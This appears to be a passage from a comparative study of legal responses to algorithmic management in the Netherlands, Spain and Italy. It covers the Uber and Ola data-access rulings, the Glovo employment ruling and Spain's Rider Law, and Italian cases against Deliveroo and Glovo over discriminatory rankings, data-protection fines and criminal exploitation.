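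If the *NRC* figure is right, nearly half the recognised parents should not have qualified. A flat minimum is easier to justify as recognition of an injustice than as repayment of a loss, because it doesn't depend on how much a parent lost. But it also means that anyone recognised as a victim receives at least €30,000, even if the original mistake was small or hard to prove.

Parents with greater losses can claim additional damages, and many are still waiting. In September 2026 one foundation was handling about 300 of these claims a month but needed to handle at least 675 to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reports that thousands of objections are also pending and that the budget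 for the whole operation is approaching €12 billion.

The group of recognised victims is still growing. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected mother. In an interim judgment, the court found that the state could have foreseen that years of repayment demands would harm the children (van Arendonk, 2026, *Rechter oordeelt*). Members of three parties put questions about the ruling to the government on 3 December (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

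### Drivers ask what the software knows

The work cases began with requests for data. According to the UK Human Rights Blog (2021), drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company, wanted their personal data in a common electronic format and the names of those who had received it. They also wanted to know whether the company profiled them or made automated decisions about them. According to WageIndicator's case summary *April 2023*, Uber drivers asked how the company matched them with passengers, set fares in advance and calculated their average ratings. A second group wanted to know why Uber had closed their accounts for alleged fraud.

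Drivers had mixed results in court at first. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court found that Ola's software had imposed deductions on drivers without human involvement, but it accepted Uber's claim that staff had made the decisions to close accounts. The following month, the court issued a default judgment against Uber in a different case. Uber had not appeared, so the judges did not weigh its account of what its staff did. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that the court treated the dismissals as solely automated and ordered Uber to take the drivers back.

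In three linked rulings on 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found for the drivers on most points. It treated several processes, including ride allocation, Uber's pricing and Ola's fraud probability scores, as solely automated decisions with significant effects. According to IViR's *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court’s Uber & Ola rulings*, this entitled the drivers to meaningful information about the logic of the systems used for matching, pricing and fraud detection. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the companies could not withhold the relevant information as a trade secret.

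The appeal court reversed the district court's ruling on the closed accounts. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the software's fraud signals before closing the accounts, but the court called these reviews little more than "a purely symbolic act", in a translation quoted by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers. Uber lost the dispute over the word "solely" in Article 22 for three of the four drivers because it could not show that its reviewers had the knowledge and authority to overrule the software.

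This test does not depend on whether the drivers had committed fraud. A reviewer who approves every flag may be right every time and still not provide meaningful human involvement. To satisfy the court, Uber would have needed to show that a person had actually made the decision. That requirement is much closer to the domination frame than to the error frame. But the drivers won only an explanation, which does not reopen an account or replace lost income.

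According to Eurofound, a court found in October 2023 that Uber had not complied with the April ruling on two drivers, one from Portugal and one from the United Kingdom. The court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

### Employees or entrepreneurs

Over the same years, FNV argued in separate cases that drivers and couriers are employees. In September 2021 the Amsterdam District Court agreed with it about Uber drivers. The court's reasons included Uber's use of algorithmic management and the disciplining effect of ratings, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam court rules in favour of employee status Uber*. The case fits the labour-dispute frame because FNV sought to have the taxi sector's collective agreement applied, but the software mattered as evidence that Uber exercised an employer's control over drivers.

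In March 2023 the Dutch Supreme Court confirmed that Deliveroo's couriers were employees, a few months after Deliveroo had left the country. The judgment listed factors that courts should weigh together, such as how the work is organised, how pay is set and whether the worker behaves like an entrepreneur. In February 2025 the court explained how this applied to Uber. No factor automatically outranks the others. The professional network GGI points out that two drivers who do identical work may therefore have different employment status, for example if one owns an expensive car and has several sources of income while the other depends on Uber.

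The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied that reasoning on 27 January 2026 when it ruled that Uber's drivers could not be declared employees as a group, according to DutchNews.nl's *Uber drivers may or may not be employees, appeal court rules* (2026). The court held that six drivers who had joined the case on Uber's side were self-employed. They had invested in their own cars, chose their hours and could refuse rides, as Insurance Journal's *Dutch Court Rules Uber Drivers Can Be Treated as Self-Employed* (2026) reports. The EU Platform Work Directive required member states to introduce a presumption of employment by December 2026, which may change the starting point for future cases.

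The same appeal court found in 2023 that software made important decisions about Uber drivers, and in 2026 that some Uber drivers were entrepreneurs. These findings are compatible because a driver may be free to refuse a ride and still have no say over which rides the software offers or at what price. In 2026 the court left the question of how Uber uses its control over rides and prices largely to data protection law.

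### How far this is a Dutch view

The SyRI judges asked how residents could defend themselves, and the appeal judges in the Uber case asked whether anyone had really considered the driver's situation. These questions don't establish that the Dutch public sees algorithmic harm as domination, partly because the drivers in the 2023 cases mostly worked in Britain. WageIndicator describes those who asked about matching and pricing as members of a British union, the ADCU, supported by Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers obtain their data. They sued in Amsterdam because Uber's European company is based there, so their cases show how Dutch judges apply EU law but reveal very little about Dutch opinion.

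Dutch procedure also makes such cases easier to bring. Article 3:305a of the Civil Code lets foundations and associations sue on behalf of a group with similar interests, and several of the organisations in the SyRI case had standing under it. Anton Ekker represented the claimants against SyRI and later the Uber and Ola drivers, and FNV took part in both the SyRI case and the employment cases. When a few experienced litigators work in both areas of law, they can make the two sound alike, whatever the public thinks.

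Dutch gig workers themselves seem more ambivalent. In *The contingencies of platform power and risk management in the gig economy*, van Doorn (2024) draws on five years of research on food delivery and domestic cleaning in Amsterdam, Berlin and New York. He finds that nearly everyone doing this work experiences platforms as both a source of risk and a way to manage other risks, such as those from debt or insecure migration status. He warns against treating algorithmic management as the main source of workers' subordination, because a platform's power over people also depends on their savings, family support and other options. Such workers might well object to the app's control and still be glad to have the work. The six drivers who sided with Uber saw employee status as a threat to their independence.

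The welfare evidence is stronger because an ombudsman and two parliamentary committees did not need to fit their criticism to Article 22 or any other legal claim. They wrote about power and the rule of law, although they could have described the repayments as a long series of mistakes. This suggests that the domination frame has real support in Dutch public institutions, at least for harm done by the state. It is unclear whether most Dutch people also think about software at work this way.

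A newer case shows how hard it is to infer the grievance from the legal claim. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* summarizes a collective claim against Uber. In it, a foundation representing drivers in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and five other countries argues that Uber's automated pay-setting and ride allocation breach Article 22. It also objects to "permanent surveillance" and opaque profiling, and wants compensation for lost earnings. Economists hired by the foundation estimate that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset now earn less per hour because of the system, losing an average of €7,508 a year. The estimate is preliminary, and it implies that about half the drivers in the dataset did not lose money. Drivers who mainly want higher pay, and who can no longer count on being treated as employees, now have a good reason to complain about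 an algorithm.

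## Spain: riders as employees and union access to the algorithm

In Spain, a courier who had stopped receiving orders sued for unfair dismissal, whereas Uber drivers who were shut out of their accounts relied on data protection law in a Dutch court. The courier worked as a self-employed contractor for Glovo, a delivery platform founded in Barcelona in 2014. In October 2017 he told the company on several days that he was too ill to work. Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 805/2020* (2020), the Supreme Court judgment in his case, records that his score in the app fell from 4.8 out of 5 on 18 October to 1 on 21 October. The score recovered within days, but he made no deliveries from November to February. He argued that Glovo had dismissed him for being ill. Only an employee can claim unfair dismissal, so the central question became whether he was an employee.

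### What made Glovo an employer

Two lower courts sided with Glovo. The courier chose his hours and his route, used his own motorcycle and phone, and could work for other companies. He could drop an order halfway through, and he had eight times in four months rejected orders he'd already accepted, without losing points.

On 25 September 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that he was an employee. It accepted that he formally had these freedoms, but found that the scoring system penalised couriers for using them. Glovo scored couriers on customers' ratings, their efficiency on recent orders and their work during the busiest periods, which it called "diamond hours". Couriers with higher scores had first access to orders. A courier who stayed at home during diamond hours lost points and then work, which the judges considered equivalent to losing employment and pay.

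| Feature of Glovo's system | Why it counted towards employment |
|---|---|
| Daily scores | They limited couriers' freedom to choose their hours |
| Reserved time slots | Missing one cost 0.3 points unless the courier could justify it |
| Constant GPS tracking | Glovo could monitor the work in real time |
| Delivery deadlines and rules on addressing customers | Glovo decided how couriers did the job |
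| Thirteen grounds for ending the contract | Some repeated the legal grounds for disciplinary dismissal |
| Prices, pay and invoices | Glovo set the rates and even drew up the courier's invoices to itself |

Some evidence suggested that the courier was not an employee. For example, he was liable to customers for damaged goods, which is unusual for an employee. But the judges gave more weight to Glovo's platform, which they considered the essential equipment because his motorcycle and phone were of little use for this work without it.

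Todolí Signes (2020), in *Notes on the Spanish Supreme Court Ruling*, argues that the court had for years been moving away from control as the test of employment. On his reading, people who contribute only their labour, with no real business of their own, are employees whether or not anyone gives them instructions. If he is right, Glovo would probably have lost even if its software had controlled riders much less.

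The courier had complained about losing work after an illness, and he won a ruling on his employment status. The judges used the swings in his score as evidence that Glovo assessed him daily. They did not examine whether the fall to 1 was a mistake or a penalty for being ill.

### A law negotiated by unions and employers

After the ruling, platforms rewrote their contracts so they could argue that the ruling no longer applied, which would have forced couriers to start suing again. The left-wing coalition government responded by opening talks with the main unions and employers' organisations (Baylos, 2022, *La larga marcha hacia el trabajo formal*). The unions wanted employee status for all platform workers and a public register of platforms. The employers' confederation CEOE wanted to limit the law to delivery and let each worker choose between employment and self-employment.

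They reached a deal in March 2021. It covered only delivery, as CEOE wanted, but gave couriers no choice of status. The unions also gained a right to information about algorithms in every company that uses them to manage staff. Platforms lobbied to restore the choice of status and won only a three-month delay. Glovo left CEOE in protest, and its rival Deliveroo announced it would leave Spain. The right-wing parties voted against the law, and one of them, Vox, challenged it in the Constitutional Court.

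The result, known as the Rider Law, took effect as a decree in August 2021 and became an ordinary statute in September. BOE's *Ley 12/2021, de 28 de septiembre* (2021), the official text, has two main provisions. The first presumes that people paid to make deliveries are employees when a company organises, directs and controls their work through algorithmic management on a digital platform. The control may be "direct, indirect or implicit", and the preamble adds that a worker's flexibility may be only apparent if using it affects their job or how much work they get. This is essentially the Supreme Court's argument about diamond hours.

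The second provision requires companies to tell the works council, the elected body that represents staff, the "parameters, rules and instructions" behind algorithms that affect decisions on working conditions, hiring or keeping a job. At Glovo, that might have included the three factors in a courier's score and the penalty for missing a slot. In the Dutch cases individual drivers asked for such information, whereas the Spanish law gives it to workers' representatives. (The EU Platform Work Directive later added its own rules on algorithms.)

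The right to information is fairly weak. Baylos places it at the lowest level of worker participation, because the employer has to inform the workers' representatives but doesn't have to consult them. The preamble also protects trade secrets, so the law doesn't clearly entitle unions to source code, although some accounts describe it as granting that right.

### What riders gained and lost

*An incomplete double movement* (Vieira, 2025), published in the *International Labour Review*, provides the most detailed evidence on the law's effects. Between July 2022 and January 2024, Vieira interviewed 21 couriers, six dispatchers, seven union leaders and two labour inspectorate officials, many of them twice. He also spent 66 hours observing couriers in Barcelona, Madrid and Valencia. The couriers worked for Just Eat or Uber Eats, which had both adopted the employee model, so the study shows what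 happened where companies initially complied. He found many of the couriers through other couriers, so they may not be typical.

All the couriers he interviewed had permanent contracts with a basic wage, set hours, paid holidays and social protection. The new status also made it easier to get a mortgage. Just Eat signed a collective agreement with the two largest unions, CCOO and UGT, covering wages, schedules and the cost of equipment.

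Many still earned too little because their contracts were part-time. One Just Eat courier said that people with poor performance figures stayed on 16 hours a week and €500 a month. That is about what the law required. Spain's minimum wage in 2023 was €1,080, paid 14 times a year, so for 16 hours of a 40-hour week the monthly average is

$$\frac{16}{40} \times \frac{14 \times 1{,}080}{12} = 504 \text{ euros}$$

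Just Eat's rotating shifts suited students but made it hard for others to take a second job.

Uber Eats hired its couriers through subcontractors, known as fleets. In late 2022 it partly returned to using self-employed couriers because a major competitor was ignoring the law, which Uber Eats regarded as unfair competition. Several fleets closed and laid off their couriers, and others cut their workforce or hours. Some couriers who had welcomed a salary began to wonder whether self-employment had been better. The unions tried to negotiate with each fleet separately but had signed no agreements by January 2024.

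Software still controlled much of the work. Uber Eats couriers had to average at least two deliveries an hour and could not reject orders without a good reason. Many fleets also required them to complete the last stage of each delivery in less than seven minutes. Missing a target could bring a "strike", usually with a deduction from pay, and repeated strikes could lead to dismissal. Unlike the self-employed Glovo courier in 2017, these employees could face a penalty for refusing an order.

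Couriers complained that the timer didn't allow for buildings without lifts or customers who didn't answer the door. Dispatchers told them that Uber Eats' algorithm assigned the orders and that the dispatchers didn't know its criteria either. At Just Eat, dispatchers could replay 30 days of a courier's movements, and one courier said he needed permission to use a toilet.

### Why access to the algorithm did little

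The new right to information could have helped with these complaints, but hardly anyone used it. No union had asked Uber Eats or its fleets for the information by the end of Vieira's study. Just Eat's collective agreement went further than the law by providing for a joint commission to audit the company's algorithms, but the company took no steps to set up the commission and the unions didn't push for it. Union representatives told Vieira that they had more urgent problems, such as equipment and faulty payslips, and that they lacked the technical knowledge to assess an algorithm.

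The labour inspectorate was no better prepared. One official said in 2022 that there had been no complaints, instructions or training on the subject, and added, "I wouldn't know what to do". A second official said 18 months later that nothing had changed and that inspectors could not judge the information companies gave them.

### Glovo's chief executive faces a possible trial

Glovo kept using self-employed couriers after the law took effect. In December 2024 it announced that it would employ its couriers in Spain, and it made the change during 2025. The change doesn't settle whether its earlier conduct was a crime.

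In July 2026 lawyers for Glovo's chief executive, Óscar Pierre, asked a judge to close a criminal case against him and accused the labour inspectorate of bias (Público, *El jefe de Glovo pide el archivo de la causa*, 2026). In September prosecutors asked for him to stand trial for a crime against workers' rights (Solé Altimira, *La Fiscalía pide llevar a juicio al fundador de Glovo*, 2026). On 22 September the judge moved the case closer to trial, reasoning that Glovo had kept the same relationship with its couriers despite rulings ordering it to hire them (Público, *El juez deja a un paso de juicio al jefe de Glovo*, 2026). Pierre had not been convicted of anything at that point. Glovo also faces separate proceedings in Italy.

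### The same apps in Brazil and Portugal

Spain's focus on employment status was not inevitable. In *Varieties and similarities of platform capitalisms*, Soeiro and colleagues (2025) compare the conflicts over platform work in Brazil, Portugal and Spain, using documents, interviews and observation of protests. They describe workers in the three countries asking for different things, though they did not count frames.

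In Brazil, the argument was largely about how workers could gain rights and keep their autonomy. Couriers held their first national strike in 2020 to demand better conditions, but had no common position on employment status. Surveys cited by Soeiro and colleagues found that most drivers and couriers reject employee status because they expect it to dictate when and where they work, although 89% want more rights if they can keep their flexibility. Couriers also want platforms to stop blocking accounts without giving them a chance to defend themselves. Many prefer an impersonal app to the harassment they associate with human bosses. A 2024 government bill offered drivers minimum hourly pay and social security but not employee status.

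Portugal introduced a presumption of employment in May 2023. It is broader than Spain's because it covers all platform work, but it applies only when at least two of six listed conditions are met. Drivers and couriers organised recent protests through WhatsApp groups, without the unions. Their main demands were better fares, a limit on the platforms' commission and more transparent algorithms, rather than employment contracts.

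Spanish couriers had closer ties to unions. Riders por Derechos (Riders for Rights) began independently, then gained legal support from established unions and met the labour minister while the government was preparing the law. Soeiro and colleagues credit organised couriers with putting false self-employment on the public agenda. The researchers chose the three countries partly for their cultural similarities, so alliances with unions and access to the courts explain the different demands better than national culture does.

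### How far Spain sees a labour dispute

Spain is arguably the clearest example of the labour-dispute frame. Labour inspectors pursued platforms for unpaid social security contributions, unions and employers negotiated the law, and prosecutors treat Glovo's conduct as a crime against workers. Courts treated the algorithm mainly as evidence of who employed the riders. Judges in Amsterdam, by contrast, treated similar facts about how software allocates work as a reason to give drivers an explanation.

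But many couriers opposed the law meant to protect them. Some protested under the slogan "sí soy autónomo" ("yes, I am self-employed") because they expected employment to bring low wages, temporary contracts and less flexibility. Platforms made similar arguments, but Vieira considers the couriers' fears partly justified, and the cuts in hours at Uber Eats' fleets support this view. These couriers mostly rejected the proposed remedy, but they still described the problem in labour terms, such as pay, conditions and status. Their wish to choose their own hours is harder to classify because it can also reflect a dislike of being under a boss's power.

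A more serious objection is that complaints about control remained after the dispute over status was settled. Couriers with permanent contracts told Vieira that they felt "like a mere pawn" and were "even afraid of the app". These complaints fit the domination frame, while complaints about a timer that makes no allowance for buildings without lifts fit the error frame. Couriers may have felt this way all along and fought over employment status because Spanish labour courts could rule on it. The unions' failure to request information doesn't show that their members were indifferent to the algorithm, since the unions had no one who could interpret the answers.

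## Italy: from a biased ranking to criminal exploitation

In Spain, the conflict over delivery apps centred on whether couriers are employees. Since 2020, Italian authorities have described the same kind of work in four different ways. A labour judge found that Deliveroo's ranking of riders was discriminatory. The data protection regulator twice fined Foodinho, the company that runs Glovo in Italy. Milan prosecutors accused both platforms of criminal exploitation, and the competition authority is investigating whether they misled their customers. Because the work changed little, these cases help to distinguish riders' objections from the issues each authority has the power to act on.

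### A ranking that ignored the reason for an absence

Until November 2020, Deliveroo riders in Italy could book work sessions for the coming week. Tribunale di Bologna's *Ordinanza* (2021), the labour court's order in the case, records how three unions described the system. Every Sunday afternoon, the app showed each rider when they could start booking. Riders with the best statistics could start at 11:00 on Monday and the others at 15:00 or 17:00, when fewer sessions were left.

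The statistics measured reliability and participation. Riders lost points if they cancelled a session with less than 24 hours' notice, or if they failed to log on in the right zone within 15 minutes of the start. For a rider who booked $b$ sessions in the past two weeks and missed $m$ of them or cancelled them late, a simplified reliability score is

$$R = 1 - \frac{m}{b}$$

Suppose three riders each book ten sessions and miss one. The first overslept, the second had a fever and the third was on strike. All three score 0.9. If riders need 0.95 to book at 11:00 (an invented threshold), they have to wait until the afternoon. The software has applied its formula correctly, but the formula ignores the reasons for absences.

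The unions called this indirect discrimination. Under EU and Italian law, a rule is indirectly discriminatory if it applies equally to everyone but puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and is not a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The protected characteristics include disability and "personal beliefs", and the Bologna judge followed Italy's Supreme Court in counting trade union commitment as a belief.

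The judge ruled for the unions on 31 December 2020. Bollettino ADAPT's *Algoritmi e lavoro tramite piattaforma digitale* quotes her reasoning that Deliveroo discriminated against riders who were on strike, ill, disabled or caring for a sick child by treating them like riders who missed a session for trivial reasons. The lower score could push them out of the priority group and significantly reduce their future chances of work. She ordered Deliveroo to publish the ruling on its website and to pay the unions damages. Fava, a lawyer who commented on the case, stresses that the system only "potentially" penalised these riders. The rule was discriminatory whether or not anyone could name a rider who had lost work because of it.

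Deliveroo disputed the unions' account, saying that booking was optional, that riders could cancel until a booked slot began without affecting their statistics, and that they were always free not to work. It had also dropped the system on 2 November 2020 and asked the judge to close the case. She refused because the unions wanted a declaration and damages as well as a change to the software. After the ruling, the company repeated that the case concerned a "historic optional booking model", in a statement quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm*.

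The judge did not have to decide whether riders were employees, because Italian law already protected self-employed riders from discrimination. The same three branches of CGIL, Italy's largest union confederation, later challenged Glovo in Palermo. According to De Petris (2024), a court there partly upheld their claim in November 2023 and found that Glovo's algorithm for distributing work discriminated on several grounds at once.

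None of the three frames fits these rulings well. The scores were correct, and the unions had not asked to change the riders' employment status. The complaint is closer to domination, since the unions noted that Deliveroo had introduced priority booking just as riders began to strike in 2017 and 2018. But a platform could comply with the ruling by making exceptions for illness and strikes, and still rank everyone else as it liked.

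### An automatic message to a dead rider

The data protection regulator, the Garante, first fined Foodinho in 2021, in a ruling that addressed error, domination and discrimination. It fined the company €2.6 million for not properly telling riders how its system worked, not ensuring that the scores were accurate, and giving riders no adequate way to reach a human reviewer or contest a decision. It also ordered the company to correct these failures and to prevent customers' and restaurants' ratings from having discriminatory effects.

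The second case began in October 2022, when a 26-year-old Glovo rider died after a road accident in Florence. The next day the company sent an automatic message saying it had deactivated his account because he had not complied with its terms.

The regulator's November 2024 decision (Garante Privacy, 2024) quotes the company's explanation that it had no standard reply for such a "dramatic situation". Foodinho also submitted an expert report stating that a person has to intervene before the company can activate or deactivate an account. The company said that deactivation was usually permanent, but that it could consider a request to reopen an account.

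The regulator fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders. It objected, among other things, that Foodinho scored riders and allocated orders automatically without adequate safeguards, and shared riders' locations with other companies even when the riders were not working. It banned the company from using facial recognition to check riders' identity and ordered it to rewrite its deactivation messages.

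The message to the dead rider was an error that a better template would have prevented. Most of the regulator's other objections fit the domination frame better, because they would still apply if every message and score were correct.

Unions have since made data protection law part of their everyday advice. NIdiL CGIL's *Controvento* (2026), a handbook for riders, contains nine model letters and proposals. Riders can use one to request their personal data from a platform and another to object to an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The other seven cover matters such as protective equipment, work in dangerous weather, access to toilets, hostile restaurants and assaults. A union chose these topics, so the list is indirect evidence of what riders want, but it suggests that the algorithm is one problem among many.

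### The platform as gangmaster

A *caporale* is a gangmaster, typically someone who recruits day labourers for farms and keeps part of their wages. Article 603-bis of the Italian penal code makes *caporalato* a crime. It covers those who recruit workers for exploitation and employers who use such workers, if they take advantage of the workers' state of need. The article lists pay far below collective agreements as one sign of exploitation.

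According to Eurofound (2026), investigators used the term "digital caporalato" in 2022 and 2023 for people who traded or rented out delivery accounts, often with false documents. These gangmasters exploited riders through the app. In February 2026, Milan prosecutors, led in these cases by Paolo Storari, accused the platforms themselves.

They placed Foodinho under judicial control on 9 February and Deliveroo Italy about two weeks later. Under this measure, a court-appointed administrator works alongside a company's managers to end an illegal situation. The table shows the prosecutors' allegations, as reported by Eurofound, Reuters' *Deliveroo's Italian arm to pay workers 40% more after labour exploitation probe* and two articles in the business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, *Gip validates commissioner of Glovo* and *The gip of Milan validates the judicial control of Deliveroo* (2026).

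| Allegation | Foodinho (Glovo) | Deliveroo Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Riders in Italy | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Riders in the Milan area | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Pay per delivery | €2.50 on average | €3 to €5 |
| Working time | 54 to 60 hours a week | Up to 17 hours a day, often seven days a week |
| Resulting pay | Up to 77% below the poverty threshold | About €1,000 a month |

At €2.50 a delivery, a rider would have to make four deliveries an hour to earn €10 before tax and expenses. The evidence on hours came largely from riders' own accounts. In the first phase of the Glovo investigation, the police interviewed 41 riders and compared their accounts with data from the riders' phones. Eurofound's *Italian court places Foodinho under supervision amid worker classification dispute* (2026) mentions testimony from 39 migrant workers.

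L'Indipendente's *Caporalato e sfruttamento la multinazionale Glovo finisce in amministrazione controllata* (2026) quotes prosecutors' claim that riders were formally self-employed but that the company's organisation of their work was "algorithmic". The app assigned orders, tracked riders constantly, measured their performance and linked the results to pay. As in Spain, these facts served as evidence that the riders were employees. The prosecutors' main charge, however, was that the pay violated Article 36 of the Italian constitution, which entitles workers to enough pay for a free and dignified life.

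Roberto Crepaldi, the judge for preliminary investigations, validated both measures. A judge in this role decides whether the evidence justifies an urgent measure and does not rule on guilt. In the Glovo case, Crepaldi held that even self-employed riders are entitled to minimum hourly pay based on collective agreements. He told the administrator to have the company "introduce an algorithm" that could guarantee pay that meets the constitutional standard, and to recalculate riders' pay to date.

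He attributed Glovo's way of setting pay to a "political choice of the company" to maximise profit by exploiting people who could not escape those conditions. This blames the managers, as Muldoon and Raekstad do. But an algorithm that always paid the constitutional minimum would satisfy the judge's order without ending what they call domination.

Both companies rejected the accusations. Glovo said riders received fair and lawful pay, and Deliveroo said its operations fully complied with Italian law. According to LaPresse, Glovo also corrected reports that it had to hire 40,000 people, pointing out that neither the court nor the prosecutors had ordered this. The judge had used the word "regularisation", which many journalists took to mean employment contracts.

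The prosecutors did not develop this approach for apps. Alvino (2026), in *Prefazione*, describes Storari's "new and innovative" use of preventive measures against labour exploitation and cites earlier cases in food delivery, logistics and fashion. A fashion house whose suppliers underpay their workers can face much the same accusation as Glovo. The exploitation frame therefore probably reflects how one prosecutor's office deals with low pay more than how Italians think about software.

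### Which hours count

In June 2026 Foodinho asked the judge to lift the control. It had raised its minimum pay from €2.50 to €3 a delivery and from €10 to €14 an hour, and it proposed a new collective agreement for riders. On 18 August Storari advised the judge to refuse, arguing that the software left out much of the time riders worked.

Il Post's *Il piano di Glovo per uscire dal controllo giudiziario non convince* (2026) explains the dispute over which time counts towards the hourly minimum. Glovo used what it called "tempo effettivo calmierato" (roughly "capped actual time"), which is based on the time spent on deliveries. Prosecutors wanted to count all the time between logging on and logging off. Il Post compares Glovo's method to deducting the time when a waiter has nobody to serve.

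The prosecutors' consultants examined the June earnings of about 26,000 riders. They found that the company's measure recognised about 855,000 hours, or 71.4% of the total. If a rider earns exactly the minimum for each recognised hour, the pay for each hour logged on is

$$14 \times 0.714 \approx 10 \text{ euros}$$

So by the prosecutors' count, €14 an hour could mean about €10 for each hour on the app. They also calculated that more than half the riders earned less than the €14 minimum, while the company said that practically all of them earned at least that much.

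USB's *Rider* (2026), a statement by a union that has organised many of the riders' protests, describes a larger shortfall. It says that waiting time was never paid and that 30% of delivery time also went unpaid. A rider who spends 100 hours on the app, 25 of them waiting, would earn about €1,000 if Glovo recognised 71.4 of the 100 hours, but €735 if it recognised none of the waiting time and only 70% of the other 75 hours. Il Post and Sky TG24's *Glovo, pm Milano* (2026) both describe the first kind of gap, between time spent on deliveries and total time available for work.

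The same figures qualify the account from February. If 855,000 hours are 71.4% of the total, the riders worked about 1.2 million hours, an average of 46 hours each for the whole month. The riders police had interviewed described working more than that in a single week. Many people evidently deliver for Glovo only occasionally, or mainly use other apps. This doesn't refute the allegation that full-time riders were exploited, but they aren't typical of the 40,000.

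The software apparently counted what Glovo had designed it to count, so the parties were disagreeing about what work is, not about a bug. Storari also called the pay system "completely opaque", impossible for riders to understand or check. His consultants needed a month of data from 26,000 people to show which hours were missing, so a rider with a single payslip would have had little chance of finding them. The complaint is therefore about unaccountable power as well as low pay.

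Deliveroo announced on 28 August that it would also raise its minimum pay from €10 to €14 an hour and limit riders' working time. Reuters reported that prosecutors did not respond publicly. Il Post explains that companies under judicial control usually agree with prosecutors on what they must change. In practice, the criminal investigation had become something like a wage negotiation in which prosecutors took the place of a union.

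### Employment status goes back to the labour courts

Storari had also asked Crepaldi to make Glovo hire its riders as employees. On 21 September the judge refused. He left the choice between employment and self-employment to the labour courts, according to an Il Giorno newspaper report carried in Zazoom's *Rider Glovo il gip respinge l’istanza del pm* (2026). The judicial control stayed in place. In NT+ Lavoro's *Spazio alla contrattazione per tutelare le condizioni di lavoro* (2026), Giampiero Falasca reads the decision as limiting prosecutors to securing minimum pay and leaving the form of the contract to others.

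Prosecutors appealed two days later. They still wanted the administrator to have all the riders hired, and they maintained that about 30% of the work went unpaid, according to Zazoom's *La procura di Milano fa appello al Riesame contro l’ordinanza del gip* (2026).

Sky TG24's *Glovo, i rider vanno pagati anche durante l'attesa dell'ordine* reports that a labour court in Turin had meanwhile recognised a Glovo rider dismissed in 2025 as a full-time, permanent employee. The court also treated waiting time as paid work and ordered Glovo to take the rider back, according to QuiFinanza's *Glovo, una sentenza stabilisce che l'attesa va retribuita* (2026). The ruling was close to what the Milan prosecutors wanted for everyone, but it applied only to the rider who had sued.

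Linkiesta's *Rider, subordinazione, e il ranking come indice del potere direttivo*, a commentary on such cases, argues that platforms use rankings less to reward riders than to exercise power over workers who are employees in disguise. In Bologna, the unions had attacked a ranking because it was unfair to riders who were ill or on strike. On this newer view, even a ranking with generous exceptions for both groups would count against the platform, because it shows that the platform is in charge.

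### Customers as victims

On 5 May 2026 officials of the competition authority (AGCM), assisted by the financial police, inspected the offices of Deliveroo Italy, Foodinho and another Glovo company. The next day the authority announced that it had opened separate investigations into the Glovo group and Deliveroo. AGCM's press release *Riders* (2026) says that the companies' codes of ethics and "About us" pages appear to have promoted standards that "may not have reflected their actual practices". The authority's concerns include working conditions, legal compliance, and each company's operating model and algorithm.

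The authority had not yet made a finding. Glovo and Deliveroo had said in February that they acted lawfully, which would presumably be part of their defence here.

In this description, the victim is a customer who orders a pizza believing that the company treats its riders well. The legal wrong is what the company told its customers, and riders' conditions matter as evidence of it. A company could therefore end the deception by deleting the claims from its website, without changing pay, rankings or contracts. Riders might still welcome the investigation, since a platform that has to prove its ethical claims may decide to improve conditions to match them.

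### Code, company or wage

News coverage of the Bologna ruling mostly blamed the algorithm. VareseNews' *Il giudice dà ragione al rider, l’algoritmo è discriminatorio* (2021) calls the algorithm discriminatory in its headline and quotes a CGIL official who called the decision an "epochal" turning point for union rights in the digital world. IREL's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* (2020), a legal summary, is subtitled "Frank is a discriminatory algorithm". Deliveroo had told the court that Frank assigned orders and had nothing to do with the booking statistics, so the program that became famous for discriminating may have been the wrong one.

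CGIL's own lawyers were more careful about blaming software. Fassina (2021), in *L'algoritmo Franck, cieco ma non troppo*, calls the algorithm "blind, but not too blind". The judge had noted that Deliveroo already corrected riders' statistics for a few kinds of absence, such as those after a technical fault. If the company could make those exceptions, it had chosen not to make them for strikes and illness.

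By 2026 pay was much more prominent. Domani's *Glovo, i pm di Milano* summarises the prosecutors' August position in its headline as "Still underpaid" and adds that riders should be hired. Prima Pagina News' *Deliveroo come Glovo* (2026) opens with exploited riders and pay below the poverty line, but then describes a breaking point between algorithms and workers' rights. After the Turin ruling, the left-wing newspaper il manifesto wrote of a rider "dismissed by the algorithm". These few headlines are not a systematic count of the coverage, and journalists who report on a prosecutor's document tend to adopt its emphasis.

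USB blames the company. Its August statement says that an employer keeps its power when it uses an algorithm instead of a human manager, and that "behind the algorithm there is an employer". The union wants riders to have employee status and be covered by the existing collective agreement for logistics, and it wants union control over the algorithm. It combines the labour-dispute frame with a demand that addresses domination. USB also had a direct interest in rejecting a new contract for riders, because the parties negotiating one had left USB out of the talks.

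The government has also adopted the prosecutors' language. In the title of Decree-Law 62 of 2026, it commits to combating "digital caporalato", a term that once described people who rented out accounts and is now an official name for a problem with platforms. CGIL (2026) objected in a memorandum to parliament that the government had issued the decree without any formal discussion with unions and employers.

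Italy's experience suggests that the three-frame scheme needs a fourth category, exploitation, in which the harm is that a company profits from workers' need by paying them less than a decent minimum. Exploitation resembles a labour dispute because the evidence is mostly about pay and hours. But a prosecutor can pursue it even if every rider has agreed to the pay, whereas the two sides in a labour dispute can settle on any lawful terms. Exploitation also resembles domination because the workers have no real way out, but it ends when pay and conditions become decent, even if the company keeps all its power over the app. It has little to do with error, since the prosecutors complain that the software does what the company wants.

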